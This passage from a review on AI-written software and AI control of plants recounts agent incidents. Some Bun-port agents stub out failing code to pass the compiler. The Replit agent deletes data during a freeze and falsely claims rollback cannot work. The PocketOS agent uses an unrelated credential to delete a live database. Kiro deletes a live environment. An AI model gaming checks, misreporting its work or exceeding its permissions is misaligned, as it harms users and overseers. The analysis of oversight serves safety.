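| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a roughly ninefold increase.

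Quality did not get worse on the rough measures available to He and colleagues. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes after merging. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a fault triggered only by a rare condition would not show up in two weeks. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They had no data on defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

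Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted ones was 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

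*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for human-only work, which makes more sense because an outsider is more likely to misunderstand the code.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

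Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The rewrite was meant to prevent a type of memory error that Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner, who created Bun, has an interest in the story because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, but he is unusually specific about what went wrong.

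He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, agents worked through all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

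The first complete translation did not run. Splitting the code into separate modules revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner gave to the agents as a list of tasks. Some agents cleared errors by replacing the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

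The agents then worked on getting the code to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, once all the tests passed on every platform. He had read much of the code himself, but one person could not closely read a million new lines in that time. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year.

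The port then turned out to have 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent Claude chose is left out of release versions, so users' copies never added the file, although developers' test copies did. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

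Developers have fixed all 19, and Sumner lists 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has. That is a very good result for a rewrite of this size. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released to the public.

Bun was also close to an ideal case, because the old program defined correct behaviour in almost every situation and the tests did not depend on the program's language. Even so, more than a million checks missed 19 faults. A company that asks an agent for new software has no old program to compare the result with.

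### Code that controls machines

Most PLCs run programs written in the languages defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3. Ladder Diagram looks like the wiring of electrical relays, so electricians can read it. Function Block Diagram connects boxes with lines, and Sequential Function Chart lays out a process as steps with conditions for moving from one to the next. Structured Text resembles an ordinary programming language. A fifth language, Instruction List, is becoming obsolete. Language models are best suited to Structured Text, but manufacturers add their own functions and dialects, which rarely appear in training data.

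A compiler helps a coding agent a great deal, because it returns a list of errors that the agent can use to try again. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that build software into physical products. One said that a language model "becomes much better" once it has access to the compiler.

In 2024 Fakih and colleagues built LLM4PLC, an early system that added formal verification to this loop. It raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The models it used are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But code that compiles can still be wrong, as a three-line program can show.

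### A pump that restarts by itself

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a pump control with these requirements. The Start button starts the pump, the Stop button stops it, and the pump must not run when the supply tank is low, because running dry would damage it. The agent writes:

```
IF Start THEN Run := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Stop THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
Pump := Run AND NOT LowLevel;
```

The program compiles and passes the obvious tests. The pump starts, stops and cuts out when the tank is low. But a low level switches off only the pump and leaves `Run` true, so the pump starts again when the tank refills, without anyone touching a button. A technician who saw the pump stop and opened it to look for a blockage without first isolating the power could lose a finger.

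Model checking can find this fault without anyone thinking of the right test. A model checker takes a program and a property, and works out whether any sequence of inputs can break the property. This program has three inputs and one remembered value, so there are only 16 combinations to consider. A program with 100 on/off values has about 10³⁰. Checkers can avoid listing them one at a time, but engineers often still have to simplify timers and continuous measurements.

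The checker needs the right property, though. The most natural one comes straight from the requirements:

G (LowLevel → ¬Pump)

G means "in every cycle", so this says that whenever the level is low, the pump is off. The faulty program satisfies it perfectly. To catch the restart, the engineer has to say what may turn the pump on:

G ((¬Pump ∧ X Pump) → (¬Start ∧ X Start))

X means "in the next cycle". If the pump is off now and on in the next cycle, someone must have pressed Start in between. The checker would report a three-cycle violation. In the first cycle, the operator presses Start and the pump runs. In the second, the operator has released the button, the level is low and the pump stops. In the third, the level is normal and the pump runs, though no one has pressed Start again.

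An agent can use that sequence the way it uses a compiler error. Its first repair would probably be to make low level clear `Run` as well:

```
IF Start THEN Run := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Stop OR LowLevel THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
Pump := Run;
```

This fixes the original sequence, but the checker would find another that fails. If the Start button is jammed down, the pump still restarts when the level recovers. The program has to respond only when the button goes from up to down, so it must store the button's position from the previous cycle.

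Even then, the property doesn't guard against a false start after a power failure. If the PLC restarts with the button jammed down, a program that starts with the button's previous state set to "not pressed" will detect a new press and start the pump. The property allows this because it accepts any change from "not pressed" to "pressed", even if "not pressed" was only the program's starting value. To rule this out, someone would have to think of power failures and write another property.

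Automatic restart is sometimes right. A pump that drains a flooded cellar should restart when the power or the water returns, without waiting for anyone to press a button. The three requirements in the example fit both behaviours, so checking against them can't show which one the engineer wanted. Tests have the same limitation. Each test compares the program's output for particular inputs with an expected result, which comes from somebody's understanding of the job. If the agent also writes the tests, and works from its own code, it may add one that expects the pump to restart when the tank refills. That test would pass and make the report to the engineer look more thorough.

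Sumner's agents could compare a new program with an old one. PLC engineers replacing an old controller may be able to do the same by running both programs on recorded inputs and looking for differences. Replacing old programs therefore seems a more promising first use for AI-written control code than adding new functions, although the recordings will contain few emergencies and matching the old program will preserve any faults it has.

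### Repairing running systems

Software needs maintenance after it is written. When an online service slows down, an engineer looks through error logs, measurements and recent changes to find the cause, then restarts part of the service, changes a setting or rolls back an update. Benchmarks test AI agents on this work by introducing a fault into a test system, giving the agent the alerts and tools an engineer would have, and checking whether it finds the cause and restores the service.

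IBM's ITBench, released in 2025, was an early benchmark for AI agents, with separate tasks for reliability, security compliance and cost control. Agents using the leading models of the time completed fewer than one in seven of the reliability tasks. That score is a poor guide to current agents, since Anthropic reports that the length of software task its models could complete rose from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later.

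Anthropic also reports that a routine upgrade on its own systems began to crash tens of thousands of jobs that train AI models. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. Because this is a single success that the company chose to publish, it shows that an agent can do the work but not how often it fails.

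A benchmark score would be more informative, but it depends heavily on what counts as a repair. Suppose a program leaks 100 megabytes of memory an hour and crashes when it has lost 2 gigabytes. Restarting it clears the alert, but it crashes again 20 hours later. A benchmark that checks the service ten minutes after the restart would record a success, and the company might also count it as one until the next crash. Agents that can restart live services can also make an outage worse, while the same mistake on a test system is harmless.

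### What companies put into production

Many industrial companies use AI for software development much more cautiously than Anthropic does. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and classified each company by its most advanced use of AI in regular production.

| Level | What the AI does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
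| 0 | Staff use their own tools privately | 0 |
| 1 | Assists with code, debugging and documents | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle limited tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents share work across stages, directed by people | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software themselves | 0 |

Fully self-written software would be level 4 or 5, and none of the companies had it in production. The sample is small, and people in large companies may not know what every department does. The researchers recruited through professional networks that favoured people who knew about AI, so the companies were probably ahead of average.

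Four of the companies were experimenting with more advanced systems than they were willing to use regularly. One, in a safety-regulated field, had agents that broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. The company could not put the agents into production because safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the agents' behaviour varied. Another used agents to review code every day and reported that fixing bugs took hours instead of days or weeks, but it did not let agents run the whole process.

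Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute this gap between what agents can do and what companies will deploy to two problems. First, agents lack information. Product knowledge is scattered across old documents, internal rules and private programming languages, and confidentiality often forces companies to use smaller models on their own computers. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because the agents "do not have all the information." Second, companies have no automatic way to confirm that an output is acceptable. Tests and code-analysis tools find particular faults, but people still have to judge whether the code meets the intent of the requirements. One safety-regulated company used two human evaluators for each code review, which is sensible but worsens the review bottleneck.

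Better models would help with some of this, since they make fewer mistakes and can search more documents. But as the pump example suggests, if the requirement doesn't specify whether the pump may restart, a better model can at most flag the omission. That would be valuable, but someone who knows the answer would still have to supply it.

The research literature has a similar imbalance. *Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, found 92 studies of agents in software development, only 13 of them in an industrial setting. Five of those 13 concerned testing, while none was mainly about writing code and none was about working out requirements. The review concludes that companies adopt agents first where they can run a check on the output. It excluded company reports and blog posts, so it would have missed a project like Bun, but Bun fits the same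 explanation because its tests came first.

One of the industrial systems helped decide whether automotive software was ready for release. A planning agent reasoned about the decision, and a second agent could carry out only actions from a fixed list. The system could still choose the wrong action from that list, just as an AI system that writes setpoints within fixed limits can still choose the wrong setpoint.

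The teams that Sun and Staron interviewed also worried about long-term maintenance. Their products may need support for ten years or more, and an engineer who repairs one has to be able to reconstruct how its software was produced. One interviewee said, "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM". Outside suppliers can change or withdraw a model at any time, and some teams had no established way to record which model and prompt had produced a piece of code.

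This matters less for finished code, because companies can archive the code itself. They can't archive their human programmers either, so they rely on written requirements, reviews and test records to help a stranger understand the program later. AI-written code needs those records at least as much, but He and colleagues found that the share of changes with a written human comment had fallen by almost half.

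## Incident reports from systems given authority to act

An agent that repairs software is often allowed to run commands on the live system as well as edit its code, so a mistake can take effect before anyone reviews it. The public records of three such mistakes are detailed enough to reconstruct what the users wanted, what the agent was allowed to change, and how people repaired the damage.

### A deletion during a code freeze

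In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the program they want and an AI agent writes and runs it. The agent had direct access to SaaStr's live data because Replit kept test and live data in a single database. SaaStr says it had never imagined this arrangement.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned empty results, then deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

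*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent acknowledged running unauthorised commands when Lemkin questioned it. The agent also told him, falsely, that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but another user might have believed the agent and given up. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent could not read Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess.

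There is little dispute about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The status of the freeze is less clear. Nolan describes it as a protective measure, but SaaStr says Replit's architecture had no way to enforce one. The freeze was therefore only a request in a conversation that the agent could ignore.

Within days, Replit began separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Some older apps took much longer to fix. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* tells the owners of certain apps copied from other apps to move to their own live databases, and gives 8 June 2026 as the shutdown date for the old shared ones.

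### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

A smaller and much more disputed case occurred in mid-December 2025, when engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal repair for a test system, which nobody depends on, but here it reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption.

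Kiro worked with the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon says that no other service was affected and that no customer contacted it about the problem. In its public reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted, how engineers noticed it or how they restored the service.

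Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and the company argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

These accounts are largely compatible. Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose it from the actions available. Whether AI "caused" the outage then depends on whether an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen differently, which public information does not establish.

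AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder wrote that this seems inconsistent with Amazon's explanation, but the inference is weak because peer review is also a sensible response to human error. The newspaper's sources also described another outage, involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, so only the December case is well enough supported to use here.

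### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, its founder was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's detailed account from the first 30 hours or so.

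The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It had no credential for this, but it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

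Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could reach was three months old, and after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could retrieve anything newer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

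Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway eventually recovered the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and it differs from Crane's in two important ways.

Crane wrote that every Railway credential had unlimited power. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower ones, including some restricted to a single project or environment, but its process for creating a credential did not make these options obvious. A credential restricted to staging should have prevented the deletion. Crane still has a point, because none of the ordinary Railway credentials Abdelwahab lists would permit changes to web addresses while forbidding deletions.

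They also disagree about the backups. According to the Railway documentation that Crane quoted, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. Crane probably could not have known on Saturday morning that his data was recoverable, so the distinction made no difference to his customers that day.

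A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind before the deletion took effect, but the same deletion sent as a direct command took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

Much of the press attention went to the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken and said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits what happened and may be right, but a language model asked to explain a mistake produces likely text about it and may have no access to the cause. In Xia's laboratory tests, too, convincing explanations often accompanied wrong commands, and the Replit agent was confident but wrong about the rollback. Investigators should therefore rely on the command log much more than on the agent's own account.

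In all three cases, a user had let the agent work on the system it damaged, or at least on the same account. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on other organisations' systems without authorisation.

### One faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610

Detailed public investigations of a learned controller damaging a plant are scarce. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes laboratory tests, published by Booz Allen Hamilton in October 2026, in which AI models reached their objectives in all eight scenarios on industrial equipment. A person approved each action that could have a physical effect. Conventional automation is a better place to look for a thorough investigation of a machine that kept acting on bad data.

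Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The automatic system at fault, called MCAS, followed fixed rules that engineers had written and did not use a learned model.

Boeing added MCAS to make the new aircraft handle like older 737s. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down without the pilots' approval by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the nose's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS read only one at a time.

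Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that a replacement sensor fitted the day before the crash read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore treated normal flight as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again using a switch on the control column. After a few seconds MCAS pushed it back down, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived and crashed about 12 minutes after takeoff.

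The crew could have countered the fault by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The previous evening, the same aircraft had behaved in the same way, and its pilots, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, had done this and flown on to Jakarta. Their written report left out important symptoms, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew understood the fault. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The investigators named nine contributing factors, including the design, the sensor's calibration, the incomplete report and the crew's handling of the emergency.

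The repetition matters most for industrial AI. Each MCAS command could turn the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, but when a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS reset and could command another 2.5 degrees. The limit on each command therefore did not limit the total. A limit of 1% per setpoint change would have the same flaw in a plant, because an AI system could make ten permitted changes of 1% in a row and move the steam by about 10%. Measuring the limit from a value the operator chose avoids this flaw, as long as the AI cannot change that value.

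Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and keeps its total effect small enough for the pilots to overcome with the control column. These changes reduced the harm MCAS could do when it was wrong, but did not make it better at measuring the airflow. They would have reduced the harm in the same way if MCAS had been a neural network.

### Comparing the causes

The four failures look quite different until one sets their causes side by side.

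| Cause | Replit | AWS | PocketOS | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Agent could alter live data | Role broader than intended | Credential covered the whole account | Repeated control of the stabiliser |
| Missing confirmation | None before deletion | No second approval | None for direct commands | None, by design |
| Bad data | Empty query results misread | None reported | Deletion assumed to affect only staging | Sensor 21 degrees too high |
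| No independent limit | Freeze existed only as an instruction | Peer review came later | 48-hour delay covered only the website | No comparison with the other sensor |
| Slow recovery | False advice about rollback | 13 hours, reportedly | More than 30 hours | Crew never diagnosed the fault |

Excessive permission is the most useful cause to fix in the software cases. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletions at Replit and PocketOS whatever the agent decided, and according to Amazon they would also have prevented the AWS outage. The work is tedious, because somebody has to check what every credential can do beyond its purpose. At PocketOS, that would have included a credential in a file that nobody associated with the agent.

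A confirmation prompt adds little safety if the agent can answer it. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a message to a person's phone. That would probably have saved his database, because a request to delete a live volume during a staging job would have looked odd. But a person who received forty harmless requests a day might approve that one too.

Crane argues that two safeguards failed at once, Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules. Both told the agent not to do destructive things unasked. They are more accurately counted as one safeguard, because both relied on the same model to follow written instructions. A single lapse by that model defeated both, just as a faulty transmitter can defeat a controller and a trip that share it. SaaStr's eleven warnings had the same weakness, and adding another would not have helped much. Instructions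 surely make bad actions rarer, but preventing them entirely requires something outside the model.

An independent limit also has to cover every route to the equipment. Railway's 48-hour delay was a good limit, but it protected only people who used the website. The equivalent mistake in a plant would be to restrict setpoints on the operator's screen while letting other software write any value directly to the controller. The screen would look safe in every demonstration, but the AI system would bypass it by writing to the controller directly.

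Bad data is the weakest parallel among these incidents. The stuck-transmitter failure described earlier and the crash of flight 610 both began with a false measurement. SaaStr mentions empty results in the Replit incident but does not say they were false, so the fault may have been entirely in how the agent interpreted them. Better instruments would help an aircraft or a distillation column much more than they would have helped Lemkin.

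### Restoring a database and restoring a reactor

Lemkin and Crane both got their data back. This was partly luck, but it was possible because the state of a database is information, and anyone can copy information exactly and keep the copy somewhere else. After a deletion, engineers load the copy, and the restored database is as good as the old one up to the moment of copying. The permanent loss is then

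records lost = records created per hour × hours since the last copy

A firm that takes 40 bookings an hour and copies its database every night loses at most 960 of them. If its latest copy is 90 days old, it loses about 86,000. If it can replay a log of every change, it may lose almost none.

This works only if a copy exists, it survives the accident, and the person who needs it knows about it. Replit's rollback met the first two conditions, but Lemkin had been told it would not work. The type of deletion matters too. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database but left the volume in place asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Someone replied that the two cases were "very different scenarios", since the company's safeguard was meant for the loss of a whole volume.

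Engineers can also reload a chemical reactor's control program and setpoints from yesterday's backup within minutes, but this leaves the contents of the vessel as they are. Suppose an AI system lets a heat-releasing reaction get 20 °C too hot. Reaction rates often double with every 10 °C or so, so the same contents now produce about four times as much heat. If they were normally 40 °C warmer than the cooling water and are now 60 °C warmer, the same cooling removes only 1.5 times as much heat. Restoring yesterday's cooling setting would therefore leave the temperature climbing faster than before. The plant urgently needs emergency cooling, a relief valve or something to stop the reaction.

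If those fail, the reactor can't be restored from a backup. A new vessel may take months to build, and people near the old one may have been killed. Even a mild case can leave a solid mass in the vessel that workers have to cut out.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has no good equivalent in a plant. A company can wait two days to delete an unwanted storage volume because keeping it does almost no harm. Delaying an action in a plant affects the plant too, and is sometimes the worst option available. On column C-1, the relief valves open two minutes after the alarm.

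However, software also has irreversible effects. The travellers who stood at rental counters that Saturday morning did not recover the lost time when Railway found the data. Backups also cannot undo the damage when an agent publishes private records. A company can restore only the data, so it needs other protection wherever somebody outside the company acts on that data before the error is discovered.

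### Why the reports give no failure rate

It is tempting to count incidents and conclude that agents are dangerous, or to notice how few there are and conclude that they are safe. Neither conclusion follows, because a rate needs a denominator:

failure rate = number of failures / hours of use

Suppose three serious deletions occurred in a year. If agents had access to live data in 10,000 sessions that year, about one session in 3,300 led to a serious deletion, a rate no sensible company would accept. If they had access in 10 million sessions, the rate was about one in 3.3 million. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many such sessions there were, and even the vendors may not know which sessions involved live data.

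The number of failures is unreliable as well. The Replit and PocketOS cases became public because their victims posted about them, and the AWS case because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Incident databases depend on what becomes public. The AI Incident Database's entry on the AWS case, *Incident 1442* (2026), rests on five reports, while the same database has 29 reports about a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017. The database also groups similar incidents as variants of the first one reported, so its number of entries doesn't show how many incidents occurred.

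Counts of AI incidents also depend on how causes are attributed. The database's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause of the AWS outage, although the description includes Amazon's denial. Conversely, Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

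Comparing agents with people also requires knowing how many changes each made. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose a company had 100 outages, 20 after changes by AI and 80 after changes by people. AI's changes would have caused outages more than twice as often as people's if AI made 10% of all changes, but less than half as often if it made 40%. Amazon presumably has these figures for its own systems, and its claim would be more convincing if it published them.

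For plants, the scarcity of public cases is even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that 50 plants let a learned controller act without approval for a year, that each plant has a serious incident once in 20 years on average, and that one incident in five becomes public. The expected number of public incidents that year is then 0.5. The chance that none becomes public is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even though a serious incident every 20 years would be a bad record for a refinery.

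Protective equipment also hides failures. If an AI system drives a column up to its trip point and the trip works, the plant loses some production and the public hears nothing. But the owner has learned that the controller causes dangerous demands on the protective equipment. An investigator may also blame an unusual setpoint on a faulty instrument or an inattentive operator, particularly if nobody recorded what the AI system recommended or did. A plant that logged every trip, handback to the operator and hour under AI control could calculate its own rate of trips and handbacks long before it had an accident to report.

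## Experiments with human operators

When an AI system hands back control of a plant, someone has to be able to run it. Decades before anyone used a neural network to control a valve, psychologists were studying whether people can take over after a machine has done the work for a long time.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known answer, in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is pessimistic. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants.

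She argues that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than routine operation. Something has already gone wrong, so the usual adjustments may not help, and the operator has to find the fault while controlling the process. Bainbridge concludes that the person who takes over needs more skill than average.

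Automation removes the practice that builds this skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves. The operator of an automated plant also lacks a current picture of the process, and on column C-1 has two minutes after the alarm to form one. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

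Watching an automatic system doesn't keep operators prepared. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and it is unclear who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and better than a person, so the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

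If these premises hold, operators of the most reliable automation need the best training, because they get the least practice. The problem can also stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant, unlike their successors, learned to run it by hand.

The paper argues from other people's experiments, and some of its premises are better supported than others. Comparisons of experienced operators with beginners show that skill matters, but not how fast an experienced operator's skill fades. The point about checking has probably become stronger since 1983. Bainbridge wanted any computer that operators must monitor in detail to make decisions by methods they could follow, even if those methods were less efficient, and operators can rarely follow how a trained network reaches its decisions.

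### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean that an operator approves each setpoint change, that the operator watches the AI system and can stop it, or that an engineer reviews the record the next morning.

These arrangements differ most when the person is slow or distracted. If changes need approval, the column stays at its old settings, which is fine in steady running but dangerous during a loss of cooling. If the operator only supervises, the AI's action stands. A review the next morning comes too late to stop an action, but it can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single decision, such as a controller using slightly more steam every week.

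The main weakness of approval, which sounds like the safest option, is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an operator reviews 12 recommendations an hour and 1% of them are wrong. A wrong one appears about once every eight hours, after roughly a hundred good ones. If the operator catches half of these errors, a bad action gets through about every 17 hours. The Sentry employee who approved a change after barely looking at the code was behaving normally for someone whose agent is usually right.

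Operators who supervise face the vigilance problem instead. Other work makes it worse, and control-room operators nearly always have other work to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks lost situation awareness, their understanding of what was happening around them and what would happen next. Highly automated cars make such tasks more tempting because the driver can look away.

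### What eighteen experiments found

The most influential evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends it. The lumberjack effect is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the automation works but does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

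Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of the work, or if it covered later stages. The stages are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, then averaged the correlations. A correlation is +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no relation.

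| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is solid, but the result for awareness only just passes the usual 5% significance test, and the one for workload just misses it. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much, so nobody can convert −0.34 into minutes lost or accidents caused. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, four found no effect and two found that awareness improved.

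The awareness measure combines questionnaires with errors, such as following wrong advice or missing a fault that the automation also missed, so it includes automation bias but does not show how often people accept bad advice. "Breakdown" meant the automation stopped completely and the person had to do the task by hand. An AI controller that keeps running on a false temperature reading is harder to notice than a complete stop, so the experiments may understate the danger of that kind of failure.

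The researchers found a steeper trade-off in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation that also chose the action. The average correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Still, it is plausible that the trade-off is steeper because a person who receives a recommendation can skip the thinking about the state of the plant that choosing an action requires.

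Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and many of the tasks were simple. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

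Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working support system might well help a crew deal with that kind of fault. The experiment did not measure routine performance. Its awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, not their current values, so general knowledge of the plant could have raised the scores. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

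The point about the valve seems to rule out treating the result as evidence about failed automation. It doesn't explain the missing workload effect, though, since more automation should reduce workload even when nothing breaks. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the trade-off holds in real workplaces, which is fair, since it is clearest in the laboratory tasks that least resemble a refinery.

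### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

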